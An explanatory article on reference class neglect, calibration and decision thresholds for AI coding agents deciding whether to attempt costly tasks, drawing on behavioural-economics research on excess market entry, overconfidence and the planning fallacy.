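# Reference class neglect in AI agents deciding whether to attempt costly tasks

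## Deciding whether to attempt a costly task

Reference class neglect is the tendency to judge a task by its own details while giving too little weight to how similar tasks turned out. Psychologists first studied it in people, but it now also matters for AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that work through a task in many steps, reading files and running commands. An agent that fails at a task has still used computing time, and it may leave damage that somebody has to pay for. The attempt decision is the choice, made before any work starts, to take the task or decline it.

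Suppose a company's login service keeps throwing errors, and the company offers the repair to a coding agent. The agent gains a dollar if its patch passes the tests and loses a dollar if it fails. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered language models contracts on these terms for solving short Python problems. The login bug comes from Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. In their opening example, an engineer asks an agent that can read the code but not run it how likely a repair is to succeed, and the agent answers 72%. A second agent reviews the finished patch and estimates 92%, but the patch fails.

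Is 72% enough to go ahead on? That depends on the stakes, and five quantities are enough to work it out:

- p, the true chance that the attempt succeeds
- q, the agent's estimate of that chance
- R, the reward for success
- L, the loss on failure
- c, the cost of trying, which falls due either way (computing time, fees, the other job the agent could have been doing)

Of these, p is the hardest to pin down, because a single job either passes or fails and nobody can read p off one result. It is best understood as the share of attempts that would succeed if the same kind of agent, with the same knowledge, faced the job many times. Kaddour and colleagues also tie the chance of success to a particular task, the underlying model and the information available when someone asks about it.

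### The threshold for an attempt

With probability p the attempt earns R, with probability 1 − p it loses L, and it costs c in both cases. Its expected value, the average result over many such attempts, is therefore

pR − (1 − p)L − c

Declining is worth zero, so an attempt pays when this expression is above zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(R + L) > L + c, and dividing by R + L gives the decision threshold:

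t = (L + c) / (R + L)

An attempt is worth making when p is above t. The agent does not know p, so it has to compare q with t.

On the dollar contract, R and L are both 1, c is 0, and the threshold t is 0.5. An estimate of 72% is well above that. But if a bad patch would take the login service down for an afternoon, L might be 9. Then t is 0.9, and the agent should turn the repair down. Running costs also raise the threshold: 20 cents of computing time on the original contract raises it from 0.5 to 0.6. If c is larger than R, t is above 1, and no chance of success is high enough to justify the attempt.

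Suppose an agent on the dollar contract estimates a 0.77 chance of success for every task. It expects to gain 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54 dollars per task. If the true chance is 0.22, the expected value is 0.22 − 0.78 = −0.56 dollars. Over a hundred tasks, the agent forecasts a profit of $54 but loses about $56. The 0.77 and 0.22 are averages that Kaddour and colleagues recorded for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, though the model gave its estimates when reviewing finished patches, not before starting.

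An error in q costs money only when it puts q on the wrong side of t. An agent that estimates 0.77 when the true value is 0.60 still makes the right choice on the dollar contract. If L rises to 2, t becomes 0.67, and the same estimate leads the agent to accept jobs that lose 20 cents each on average. Underestimates also do harm, but it is harder to see because the profit from a wrongly declined job never appears in any account.

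Work on hallucination, in which language models confidently state falsehoods, applies the same rule to plain question answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling a model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. Substituting R = 1, L = t/(1 − t) and c = 0 into the formula above also gives a threshold of t. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, instead fix a penalty λ for mistakes and derive the threshold λ/(1 + λ). At the highest penalty they use, 100, a model should answer only when it is about 99% sure. The threshold has to change with the stakes, but according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), several earlier training methods reward right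 answers and penalise errors at a fixed rate, which builds in one attitude to risk whatever the user's needs.

An agent deciding whether to attempt a repair has to estimate its chance of success before it has a patch to rate. This is harder than judging an answer to a trivia question, which a model can often produce first and then rate. Barkan and colleagues call an estimate made before the attempt "in-advance" confidence, and note that researchers have studied it much less than after-the-fact confidence.

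The rule also assumes that losing a dollar is exactly as bad as gaining one is good. If one failure could ruin the owner, they will want a threshold higher than t. An agent that takes on hundreds of jobs has less reason for extra caution. At p = 0.6, a single dollar contract loses money 40% of the time, while a run of a hundred independent ones loses money overall only about 2% of the time. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that people miss this averaging because they look at each choice by itself, and so become too timid. The 2% figure depends on the contracts being independent, though. A hundred repairs that would all fail for the same reason, such as a misconfigured test environment, are closer to one big bet.

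### Calibration and discrimination

The decision now depends on q, and estimates can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. Calibration is agreement between estimated chances and results, so about 70% of the tasks to which an agent gives a 70% chance should succeed. An agent is overconfident by the amount its average estimate exceeds its actual success rate. Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. It is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing at random, and 1 is perfect.

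Ten invented repair jobs show how far apart the two can come:

| Job | Result | Agent A's estimate | Agent B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 2 | success | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 3 | success | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 4 | failure | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 5 | success | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 6 | failure | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 7 | failure | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 8 | failure | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 9 | failure | 0.65 | 0.40 |
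| 10 | failure | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Agent A's estimates average 0.81, but only 40% of the jobs succeed, so its overconfidence is 0.41. Its ranking is still nearly perfect. The four successes and six failures form 24 success-failure pairs, and only one pair (jobs 4 and 5) is in the wrong order, so its AUROC is 23/24, or 0.96. Agent B gives every job a 40% chance, which makes it perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because it doesn't rank any job above another.

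On the dollar contract, Agent A accepts all ten jobs, forecasts a profit of $6.20 and loses $2. Agent B declines every job and earns nothing. Perfect foresight would have earned $4. Agent A is far easier to correct, however. Subtracting 0.41 from each of its estimates leaves only jobs 1 to 3 above the threshold, for a profit of $3. This correction can't help Agent B because it doesn't rank the jobs. Barkan and colleagues designed their contracts so that the ability to rank jobs would matter. They chose jobs that the model had an even chance of solving, so accepting everything and declining everything both have an expected profit of zero.

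People can closely resemble Agent A. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses and asked when they would submit them. The average forecast was 33.9 days and the average result was 55.5, excluding four students who still had not finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third met their own best estimate. Still, students who predicted a longer wait tended to take longer, with a correlation of .77 between forecast and result.

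Buehler and colleagues also asked the same students when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could. Those forecasts averaged 48.6 days, which was closer to the actual average. But the typical error for an individual student hardly changed (23.2 days, compared with 22.6 for the best estimates).

### The inside view and the outside view

If q is often too high, the agent needs a better way to estimate it. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* also argues that people usually treat the problem they face as unique, so they base their forecasts on plans and scenarios and neglect the statistics of the past. The inside view is an estimate built from the details of the case. The outside view starts from the record of similar cases. The reference class is the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar, and the base rate is the share of them that succeeded.

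Kahneman learned the difference from a project of his own. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reprints the story from the 1993 paper. In 1976 he was on a team in Israel writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. About a year in, he asked everyone to write down how many more months a complete draft would take. The guesses ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how other teams had fared from the same point. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. When asked whether anything suggested that this team was better, the expert said no, it seemed slightly below average.

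In the repair job's terms, the base rate of success was about 0.6. The record also showed that c was at least seven years of work, where the team had been counting on about two. The team members had professional training in the logic of forecasting, and none of them challenged the figures. They dropped the subject, carried on, and finished about eight years later. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) adds that hardly anyone used what they produced.

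Kahneman's story is weak evidence, as he conceded in a later retelling in McKinsey Quarterly, where he attributed the close match between the expert's figures and the outcome to luck. His case for the outside view is more modest. He argues that a well-chosen reference class gives a rough estimate, which the forecaster can then adjust for the particulars. For example, a forecaster guessing a woman's height would start with the average for women in her city, then raise the guess a little on learning that her son is the starting center on his school basketball team.

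Flyvbjerg turned this into a three-step procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster finds a class of past projects broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. British transport planning has used a version of this procedure. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that in that version, a funder willing to accept a 50% risk of overrun adds 15% to the estimated cost of a road, and one who will accept only a 20% risk adds 32%. For rail, a funder accepting a 50% risk adds 40%. These additions come from the overruns of completed projects, so planners can apply them without studying the new project in detail.

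Even a brief reminder of past results can make predictions more realistic. Flyvbjerg cites a study in which new college students expected, on average, to outperform 84% of their peers. When researchers first asked a second group about their own entrance scores and those of their peers, the ratings were 20% lower. They were still too high, but the questions lowered them even though both groups already knew the relevant facts.

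To take an outside view of the login repair, the agent would first count how many of its past repairs passed their tests. It could also include other agents' repairs, or count only repairs to login code, and each choice may give a different base rate. Buehler and colleagues make a similar distinction for people, between personal base rates (one's own past) and population base rates (everybody else's). They also note that past experiences can look so different from each other that it is hard to say which ones are comparable.

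The curriculum team had a usable base rate and went ahead regardless. Perhaps they did not believe it applied to them, or perhaps they believed it and could not bring themselves to stop. Economists who study why too many people enter markets distinguish wrong estimates from choices that go against one's own estimate. Either could explain why AI agents take on tasks they then fail, and it matters which one does. It also matters when an agent should rely on the success rates of similar past tasks, and whether prompts or feedback based on those rates improve its decisions.

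## Reference group neglect and reference class neglect

Unlike Kahneman's curriculum team, most new businesses have competitors, so their chances depend partly on who else decides to open. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) created a small laboratory market to test whether people enter too often when success depends on being better than the other entrants. Danková and Servátka (2019) repeated the experiment in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* and compared their design and results with the original.

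### The market game

Camerer and Lovallo held eight sessions with 12 to 16 people in each. In every round, each person had $10 and learned whether the market had two, four, six or eight places. Everyone then decided at the same time whether to enter. Those who stayed out kept their $10. The highest-ranked entrants filled the places and shared $50, with more for the higher ranks, and the other entrants lost $10. With four places, for instance, the winners got $20, $15, $10 and $5.

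Chance decided the ranks in half of the 24 rounds, and a test decided them in the other half. The test was a set of brain teasers in two sessions and a quiz on sports and current events in the other six. Participants took it only after making all 24 decisions, so they couldn't find out along the way how good they were. The random rounds were a control, since a person who simply likes gambling should enter often in both halves.

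Once all the places are full, the entrants together make $50 minus $10 for each entrant beyond the number of places, so five extra entrants reduce the total profit to zero. Camerer and Lovallo's groups made an average of $16.87 per round when ranks were random, which corresponds to about 3.3 extra entrants. When ranks depended on skill, they lost an average of $1.56 per round, which corresponds to about 5.2.

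A loss of $1.56 isn't alarming in itself, because it makes sense for people to keep entering until the profit has nearly gone. The bigger losses came from people who knew what they were volunteering for. For four of the sessions, the recruiters said beforehand that pay would depend on knowledge of sports and current events, and that somebody very good might earn a considerable sum. The last column here follows from the profit rule above:

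| Recruitment | Ranks | Average profit per round | Entrants too many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invitation | random | $19.79 | 3.0 |
| Ordinary invitation | skill | $10.83 | 3.9 |
| Invitation mentioning skill | random | $13.96 | 3.6 |
| Invitation mentioning skill | skill | −$13.13 | 6.3 |

When ranks depended on skill rather than chance, the ordinary recruits earned about $9 less per round and the volunteers about $27 less. The volunteers entered more often, although they had good reason to be careful because everyone else in the room had answered the same invitation.

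*Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* notes that most participants in Camerer and Lovallo's experiment forecast the number of entrants without bias. They expected the average entrant to lose money but expected to make some themselves. Hogarth and Karelaia doubt that this proves overconfidence, because when rank depends on skill rather than a random draw, even a rough idea of their own skill gives some people a reason to enter. Camerer and Lovallo also allowed that some failed businesses were reasonable bets despite a low chance of success.

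### Who the rivals are, and how similar attempts ended

Camerer and Lovallo attributed the volunteers' losses to reference group neglect, which is judging the chance of winning as if rivals were drawn at random from everyone who could have entered, when the actual rivals are the people who chose to enter. In *The Influence of Overconfidence and Competition Neglect on Entry into Competition*, Schüssler (2018) writes the correct quantity as Pr(rival is strong | rival entered) and the one used by a person who neglects the reference group as Pr(rival is strong).

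A small example shows how the substitution can lead to a bad decision. Suppose half of all people are strong at a quiz, and that 80% of the strong and 20% of the weak choose to compete. Then 80% of the competitors are strong. A strong player always beats a weak one, and equal players each win half the time. Someone with a 60% chance of being strong would beat a random member of the public 55% of the time, but would beat a random competitor only 40% of the time. If a winner gains a dollar and a loser loses one, competing is worthwhile only when the chance of winning is above 50%. A person who relies on the 55% figure therefore enters a contest they should have declined, even if they correctly estimated their own chance of being strong.

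Reference class neglect, by contrast, means ignoring how similar attempts ended, and it can occur without rivals. The curriculum team showed this neglect or something close to it.

In the quiz example, a record of earlier contests would have been enough. People with the same 60% chance of being strong had won 40% of the time, because they too had played against strong volunteers. The person could have declined based on that figure without thinking about the rivals. Studying the rivals is a weaker substitute for the record, since a founder can eat at every restaurant in the street and still never ask how many new restaurants close. The record is reliable only while the field stays the same. If a new invitation draws in better players, 40% is too high an estimate.

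*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) bears on reference class neglect, though people often cite it as evidence about competition. In the spring of 1985, 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners estimated the odds, out of ten, that their business would succeed. Of them, 81% said seven or better, and a third said ten. Asked about "any business like yours", only 39% said seven or better. The average was 8.1 for their own business and 5.9 for businesses like it. Among the 860 owners who gave businesses like theirs an even chance, 652 rated their own higher, and 183 of those were certain of success.

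So these owners had a base rate in mind and mostly set it aside. Even that base rate was optimistic, since 50% to 71% of businesses in the studies that Cooper and colleagues reviewed had closed or changed hands after five years. The owners' circumstances didn't justify the gap between the base rate and the odds they gave themselves, either. Nine characteristics that earlier research had linked to success, including education, previous ownership and starting capital, together explained about 1% of the variation in those odds.

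However, the typical owner had already been in business for a year when surveyed, so the answers aren't the estimates owners made when deciding whether to enter. People tend to talk up a choice once they have made it, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge. The question also left "succeeding" undefined, and a business that changes hands hasn't necessarily failed.

### Overestimating oneself and outranking others

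When a business owner puts their own chance of success at eight in ten and everybody else's at six in ten, the answer mixes two beliefs that psychologists now separate. Overestimation is thinking that one's performance is better than it is, and overplacement is thinking that one ranks higher among other people than one does. Overestimation can hurt an engineer working alone on a repair, but payoffs in Camerer and Lovallo's game depended on rank, so players who knew their own quiz scores exactly could still go wrong by misjudging the other players' scores.

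Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007), in *What Competition?*, studied founders, professionals who had considered starting a firm and decided against it, and participants in an entry experiment. All three groups explained their decisions mainly by their own competence or incompetence and paid relatively little attention to how strong the competition was. This self-focus can draw people in, but it can also keep them out, since someone who finds a task hard may stay away without considering that rivals find it hard too.

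In entry games, Moore and Cain (2007) found that too many people entered contests on easy tasks and too few entered contests on hard ones. The excess entry persisted through twelve rounds of full feedback. They explain both effects without assuming that people are vain. Suppose everybody scores 9 out of 10 on an easy quiz. A player who remembers it going well, but isn't sure, might guess 8 for themselves. They know less about the other players, so they guess something closer to an ordinary score for them, perhaps 7. The player has underestimated their own score but still believes they are ahead. On a hard quiz where everybody scores 1, the same player might guess 2 for themselves and 3 for the others, which overestimates their own score but leaves them believing they are behind.

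Cain, Moore and Haran (2015), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, tested whether people enter competitions because they overestimate their own performance or because they overrate themselves relative to others. They gave 160 people two ten-question quizzes, one easy and one hard, and had them choose which to compete on in groups of 40. One contest had a $90 prize and the other $45, and a higher rank among the entrants earned more tickets in the draw for the prize. On the easy quiz, people scored 6.96 on average but guessed 5.86. On the hard one, they scored 3.61 but guessed 4.60. If overestimation drove entry, the hard contest should have attracted more people, but 107 of the 160 chose the easy one, where they tended to overrate their position relative to the others.

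Entrants gave up money by preferring the easy contest, where the average expected prize was $2.52, compared with $5.09 in the hard one. Doubling the prize made little difference, as the easy quiz attracted 70% of people when it carried the $90 prize and 64% when it carried the $45 prize. Participants even expected the easy contest to be more crowded. Only 46% chose the contest that was more valuable by their own estimates, which is no better than chance, so wrong beliefs can't fully explain their choices.

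In a second experiment, Cain and colleagues let people stay out and take a 10% chance of $15, but few did. They also had half the participants estimate everybody's scores before choosing. Of those who made the estimates, 65% chose the easy contest, compared with 64% of those who didn't. Cain and colleagues concluded that people underestimate the competition more than they forget it, and that telling entrepreneurs to consider their rivals won't help much unless they also get better information about them.

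Outside the laboratory, industries that people rated as easier to succeed in also had more new firms for their size. This fits reference group neglect, although an industry may look easy because many people start businesses in it.

### Does the neglect hold up?

The second experiment still does not rule out reference group neglect. Cain and colleagues asked participants to estimate the scores of all 39 other people and how many would enter each contest, but not the scores of those who would enter. A person can think carefully about the whole group and still miss that the entrants are a self-selected part of it.

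Schüssler tested that point directly. Her participants in Munich had three minutes to add up rows of five two-digit numbers. They could take 50 euro cents for each correct answer, or compete against an opponent from an earlier session and get one euro for each correct answer if they won and nothing if they lost. In half the sessions, the opponent was a random person from the earlier group. In the other half, it was somebody who had chosen to compete, and those people were better at adding. Participants who understood this should have lowered their estimate of their chances against these stronger opponents and competed less often.

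Participants did not adjust their stated chances of winning for the stronger opponents. Entry fell by about five percentage points, which Schüssler could not distinguish from no change. In half the sessions, she also told participants their own score and the distribution of scores in the reference group. This corrected their beliefs about performance, particularly for those whose beliefs had been least accurate, but they still ignored who had chosen to compete.

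This is the most direct evidence for reference group neglect, with two reservations. First, the analysis included only 189 people, and the margin of error on the change in entry runs from a fall of about 17 percentage points to a rise of 7, so the study could have missed a moderate response. Second, there was no excess entry, since a third of the participants competed and 36% would have gained by competing. Reference group neglect encourages people to enter, but other factors, such as dislike of risk, can discourage them just as much.

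Replications of the original market game gave weaker results. Camerer and Lovallo's last six sessions included only men, so Danková and Servátka recruited equal numbers of men and women, 118 people in New Zealand and 112 in the Czech Republic. In New Zealand, the average profit fell from about $29 with random ranks to $26 with skill ranks. In the Czech sessions, which replaced the quiz with addition problems, it fell from 235 crowns to 207. Both drops are in the same direction as the original result, but each is small enough to be due to chance.

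Volunteering for a skill contest did not reliably increase entry either. In New Zealand, women who answered the invitation mentioning sports trivia chose to enter 27% of the time, compared with 43% for women who received the ordinary invitation. The first group also did worse on the quiz than the men who volunteered, so staying out was sensible.

It is unclear how much these results count against reference group neglect, because the volunteers didn't score better than the ordinary recruits in either replication. If the invitation didn't produce a stronger field, the volunteers had no stronger competition to neglect. Camerer and Lovallo did not report their participants' scores, so we don't know whether their volunteers were better than average. The replications do undermine the size of the original effect and any assumption that it will appear in every group of people and on every task.

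### AI agents with and without rivals

Repairing the login service is a solo job. The tests pass or fail regardless of what other agents do, so there is no group of rivals to neglect. If an agent ranks itself above every other coding tool, that belief does no harm unless the agent also raises q. But the agent shows reference class neglect if it arrives at 72% because the bug looks simple and gives no weight to how often similar repairs passed their tests. The coding tests by Barkan and colleagues and by Kaddour and colleagues are also solo jobs, so reference group neglect can't explain any overconfidence they found.

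Now suppose the company sends the agent only the repairs that another tool has already failed to fix. Out of 100 repairs, 70 are easy and 30 are hard, and the agent can fix 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Its success rate over the full 100 is 69%. The other tool goes first and fixes 80% of the easy repairs and 10% of the hard ones, which leaves 14 easy and 27 hard. If the two tools' failures are unrelated among repairs of the same difficulty, the agent will fix about 18 of these 41, or 44%. On the dollar contract, it should accept an average job from the full list and decline an average job from the leftovers. An agent that keeps using 69% will accept the leftover jobs and lose about 12 cents on each, on average.

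This resembles the quiz example because somebody has ignored a selection in both cases. Schüssler mentions a more general term from economics, selection neglect. But the other tool isn't a rival, since it has finished and can't take the reward away. Instead, the set of tasks has changed. The agent would find the 44% in a record of second attempts but would be misled by a record of all repairs, so the problem is finding the right reference class.

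Rivals matter again when many agents want the same scarce thing, such as a delivery slot or an underpriced share, and many of them run the same model. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) studied this in *Crowded at the Frontier* using the minority game. In each round, eleven agents choose side A or side B at the same time. Agents on the side with fewer players gain a point and the rest lose one. Some agents ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others ran its smaller relative, Flash-Lite. Each agent could see the last three winning sides, its own recent choices and its total score, but not which models the others were running. Chong and colleagues played 100 rounds per run, discarded the first 50, and did one to three runs for each mixture of models.

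| Pro agents out of 11 | Pro, points per round | Flash-Lite, points per round | Pro's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | −0.26 | |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 | +0.11 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.04 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 | −0.33 |
| 11 | −0.40 | | |

Rounding accounts for the small mismatches. Agents lose points on average because the losing side is always the larger one. Eleven agents tossing coins would each lose about 0.25 points per round, so a population of only the stronger model did considerably worse than chance.

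The reason seems to be that the Pro agents moved together. In the mixed groups the correlation between their choices was between 0.22 and 0.25, while for Flash-Lite it was close to zero. Chong and colleagues worked out in advance what should happen if the stronger agents all followed one rule. Suppose each weaker agent leans towards a predictable side, choosing it with probability ½ + ε, and each stronger agent picks the opposite side with probability s. One stronger agent profits from the lean. As their share f grows, they start to fill up the winning side themselves, and the two pulls cancel when

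f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2s − 1)

With the measured values, ε = 0.039 and s = 0.737, f* is 0.14, or between one and two agents out of eleven. The observed advantage disappeared at a share of about 0.13. For six Pro agents, the model in which they all follow one rule predicts a disadvantage of 0.30, and the measured disadvantage was 0.33. If they had split between the two sides, they would have had an advantage of 0.36.

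These results come from few runs. The sampling range for f* is 0.07 to 0.25, the result for six Pro agents comes from two runs, and the lone Pro agent's advantage is smaller than its standard error. The disadvantage at six is the more reliable finding, since six agents with any shared habit form a majority whichever side they favour. Even a habit unrelated to how the agents judge the other players would produce the −0.28.

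For the same reason, the result does not prove reference group neglect. The agents didn't know that they were playing copies of themselves, they could not decline to play, and nobody asked them how likely they were to win. They behaved as if they were ignoring who their rivals were, but they didn't have that information. Two other studies that Chong and colleagues describe come closer to showing reference group neglect. Sinishaw and colleagues told agents that they were facing copies of themselves, and several open-weight models still did worse than the game-theory benchmark in games that reward being different. Ballestero and colleagues paired each of 16 models with a copy of itself and rewarded the pair for choosing differently. The copies still made the same choice 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

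The volunteers in Camerer and Lovallo's game risked meeting rivals who were better than they assumed. A Pro agent's rivals are the same as it is, and judging its own ability correctly doesn't solve that problem. Chong and colleagues tried giving every agent a private random number that it could use to vary its choice. This lowered the correlation in groups with two or six Pro agents but did not restore the advantage, and most choices didn't follow the number. A record of past rounds can show an agent that its usual side tends to be too full, but if every copy reads the same record and switches, the other side fills up.

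## Belief error, choice error and noisy judgement in human entry decisions

Ignoring rivals or past results leaves an agent with a wrong estimate of its chances, but ventures also fail for other reasons. Some people enter markets even though they estimate that their chances are poor, and others make a sensible bet and lose. Economists have tried to tell these cases apart because they need different remedies. For example, better information about the odds won't help someone who already knows them and enters anyway.

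### Four explanations of failed entry

Some businesses that close haven't failed. When an industry is unusually profitable, firms may enter, make money for a while and leave once competition has brought profits down. Hogarth and Karelaia cite figures showing that about half of new firms close within four years, but that owners considered only about two-thirds of those closures unsuccessful. An owner who planned a short stay and made money has made neither a belief error nor a choice error.

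Other businesses fail even though starting them was a gamble worth taking. If success pays nine times what failure costs, the decision threshold t is 0.1. Somebody with a 20% chance of success should go ahead, although four out of five such people will fail. Business payoffs roughly follow this pattern, with many failures and a few large successes. *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* (Åstebro, Herz and colleagues, 2014) reviews data on 510,654 American businesses founded in 1996. More than half had failed within six years, while 175 had annual sales above $100 million. Among start-ups with venture capital, the founders' shares ended up worthless in almost three-quarters of cases but were worth $5.8 million on average.

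It is less clear that those founders made a good bet. Hall and Woodward, who studied the venture-backed firms, calculated that a person with an ordinary dislike of risk should turn down such a deal, given its low salary. A founder who doesn't mind risk could reasonably accept it, so the same decision can be right for one person and a choice error for another with the same estimate.

The other two explanations are belief errors. A founder may underestimate the competition or overrate their own skill, and either mistake makes q too high. They are hard to tell apart from outside because an owner who gives their business an 80% chance of success rarely explains why. But they can be corrected by different information. The scores Schüssler gave her participants, for example, corrected their view of themselves but not of their rivals.

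None of these explanations describes a person who knows the odds are bad, has no special liking for risk, and enters anyway.

### Entering against one's own estimate

To look for such people, Fischbacher and Thöni (2007), in *Excess entry in an experimental winner-take-all market*, took skill out of the decision. Groups of seven or eleven students decided at the same time whether to enter a market. A random draw then picked one entrant, who took the whole prize, and the other entrants got nothing. Staying out paid 40 or 50 points with equal probability, so 45 on average. The prize grew with the number of entrants, but too slowly to make up for the longer odds:

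| Entrants | Prize | Average per entrant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 130 | 65 |
| 3 | 155 | 51.7 |
| 4 | 175 | 43.8 |
| 5 | 190 | 38 |
| 6 | 200 | 33.3 |
| 7 | 205 | 29.3 |

If two people are in, a third gains by joining, getting 51.7 instead of the 45 from staying out. A fourth would get only 43.8 and should stay out. Three entrants is therefore an equilibrium, a state in which nobody can do better by changing only their own decision. In other equilibria, some players enter with a set probability, and the average number of entrants can be as high as 3.80. The range from 3 to 3.80 is the same for both group sizes.

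Over ten rounds, an average of 4.11 students entered in the groups of seven and 5.32 in the groups of eleven. Fischbacher and Thöni also had everyone guess how many others would enter, and paid a small bonus for correct guesses. In the groups of seven, the average guess was 3.49 and the true average was 3.52. In the groups of eleven, the students slightly overestimated the number of rivals, which should have kept some of them out.

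Of the 689 entries in the experiment, 402 came from students who had guessed that at least four others would enter. By their own guess, they were giving up 45 points for an average of 38 or less. A liking for risk doesn't seem to explain this. The points were chances in a final lottery for 50 Swiss francs, a method of payment that in theory makes attitudes to risk irrelevant. The students' answers to questions about risk also didn't predict how often they entered.

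But Fischbacher and Thöni never asked the students how likely they thought they were to win. A student who felt lucky, or who believed they could influence the draw, would have made a belief error. In *Explaining excess entry in winner-take-all markets*, Laferrière, Staubli and Thöni (2022) had 154 students in groups of 14 play two versions of the game. In one, the winner took the whole prize. In the other, the entrants split it equally, so entering had the same average payoff with much less risk. An average of 4.39 students entered when the prize was split and 6.08 when the winner took it all. Most people dislike risk, so more students should have entered when the prize was split.

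Laferrière and colleagues then tested several possible reasons. The students did not underestimate the number of rivals more in the winner-take-all version. To measure the feeling of control over chance, the researchers let each student pick a lottery symbol and bid to keep it, though every symbol had the same odds. The amount a student bid was unrelated to how often they entered the market.

Enjoyment of beating other people didn't explain the result either. Another 53 students made the same decision without live opponents, with the number of rivals taken from the records of earlier groups. They entered 47.5% of the time. When the researchers then gave them a table showing how often each number of entrants had occurred, they still entered 42.5% of the time, about the same as in the real game. The table's frequencies imply an 18% chance of winning and an average of about 34 points for entering,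 compared with a guaranteed 45 for staying out.

This is close to a pure choice error, since the students had everything they needed to work out the odds. But they had to combine many possibilities to get the 18%, so some may have miscalculated.

Laferrière and colleagues favour an explanation from prospect theory, a theory of how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people give small probabilities too much weight in their decisions, even when they know the probabilities. The researchers estimated the strength of this tendency from other students' choices between lotteries. At the level of entry that their model predicts, an entrant has about a 14% chance of winning anything but acts as if the chance were 26%. The model correctly predicts more entry when the winner takes everything, but the estimates for individual students did not reliably predict how often each one entered.

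### Tastes that look like errors

People may also enter because they like something about the venture besides its payoffs, possibly its ambiguity, which means not knowing the odds. In *The Impact of Overconfidence and Ambiguity Attitude on Market Entry*, Gutierrez, Åstebro and Obloj (2020) manipulated people's confidence and compared contests of skill with contests of chance. Overconfidence increased entry only in the skill contests. Regardless of their confidence, people also preferred a bet with unknown odds when the result depended on their own skill. Todesco reports in *For Love of Ambiguity Entrepreneurs Kiss Toads That Will Never Become Princes*, an article about the experiment, that it had 227 participants and that this preference accounts for 36% of the gap in entry between the two kinds of contest.

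That weakens a common way of measuring overconfidence. Camerer and Lovallo inferred overconfidence from the extra entry when ranks depend on skill, but some of it could come from people who judge their chances correctly and like betting on themselves.

Åstebro, Fossen and Gutierrez (2026), in *Attitudes Toward Ambiguity Among Self-employed and Incorporated Entrepreneurs*, distinguish ambiguity aversion, an unwillingness to act when the odds are unknown, from ambiguity sensitivity, how much a person's actions change when their estimate of the odds changes. A completely insensitive person acts the same way whether they estimate the odds at 30% or 70%, so correcting their estimate would not change what they do.

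Åstebro and colleagues measured people's aversion and sensitivity to ambiguity in a large Dutch survey between 2018 and 2021, using choices with real money at stake. Owners of incorporated businesses were less averse to ambiguity than employees. Self-employed people without a company were more sensitive to it, so their actions followed their estimates more closely. The survey cannot show whether these attitudes led people into business or developed afterwards.

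Independence may matter more than either attitude. The 2014 review by Åstebro and colleagues describes several attempts to estimate its monetary value. One study found that people who had run a business for ten years had earned 35% less than they could have as employees. Another put the non-monetary benefits of self-employment as high as 143% of annual income. Both figures come from treating low earnings as a sacrifice owners willingly make to be their own boss, so the figures also include any money owners lose by mistake.

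Laboratory estimates are smaller and more direct. In one experiment, people gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings so that their pay would depend on their own answer to a question rather than a partner's. In a Chinese study, business owners were more eager than other people to enter a contest of skill but didn't overrate their relative performance, so they may just like competing. Laferrière and colleagues found no sign of a taste for competition, but in their game a random draw picked the winner.

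Tastes like these are not necessarily errors. Suppose somebody estimates a 40% chance of success on the dollar contract, where success pays a dollar and failure costs one. An attempt loses 20 cents on average, but if the person values the satisfaction of trying at more than that, they are right to go ahead. A coding agent that repairs a company's login service is different because the company bears the loss. The agent should use the company's payoffs in its decision, and should count a liking for difficult repairs only if the company shares it.

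In their review, Åstebro and colleagues find no single cause that accounts for all the evidence on entrepreneurs. They note that even studies supporting one explanation often can't rule out the others.

### Noise without bias

An agent can also lose money when it has no taste for risk, follows its estimates exactly, and is right on average. Suppose it faces 100 tasks on the dollar contract, each with a true success chance of 0.4, and randomly rates 50 of them at 0.2 and 50 at 0.6. Its average estimate is 0.4, which is correct. The agent declines the tasks it rated 0.2 and attempts the other 50. It expects to gain an average of 20 cents per attempt, or $10 in total, but it loses an average of 20 cents per attempt, or $10 in total.

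On the attempted tasks, the agent's average estimate is 0.6 and its success rate is 0.4, because the decision rule has selected the estimates that were too high. Anybody who looked only at those tasks would conclude that the agent was overconfident, although it isn't across all 100 tasks.
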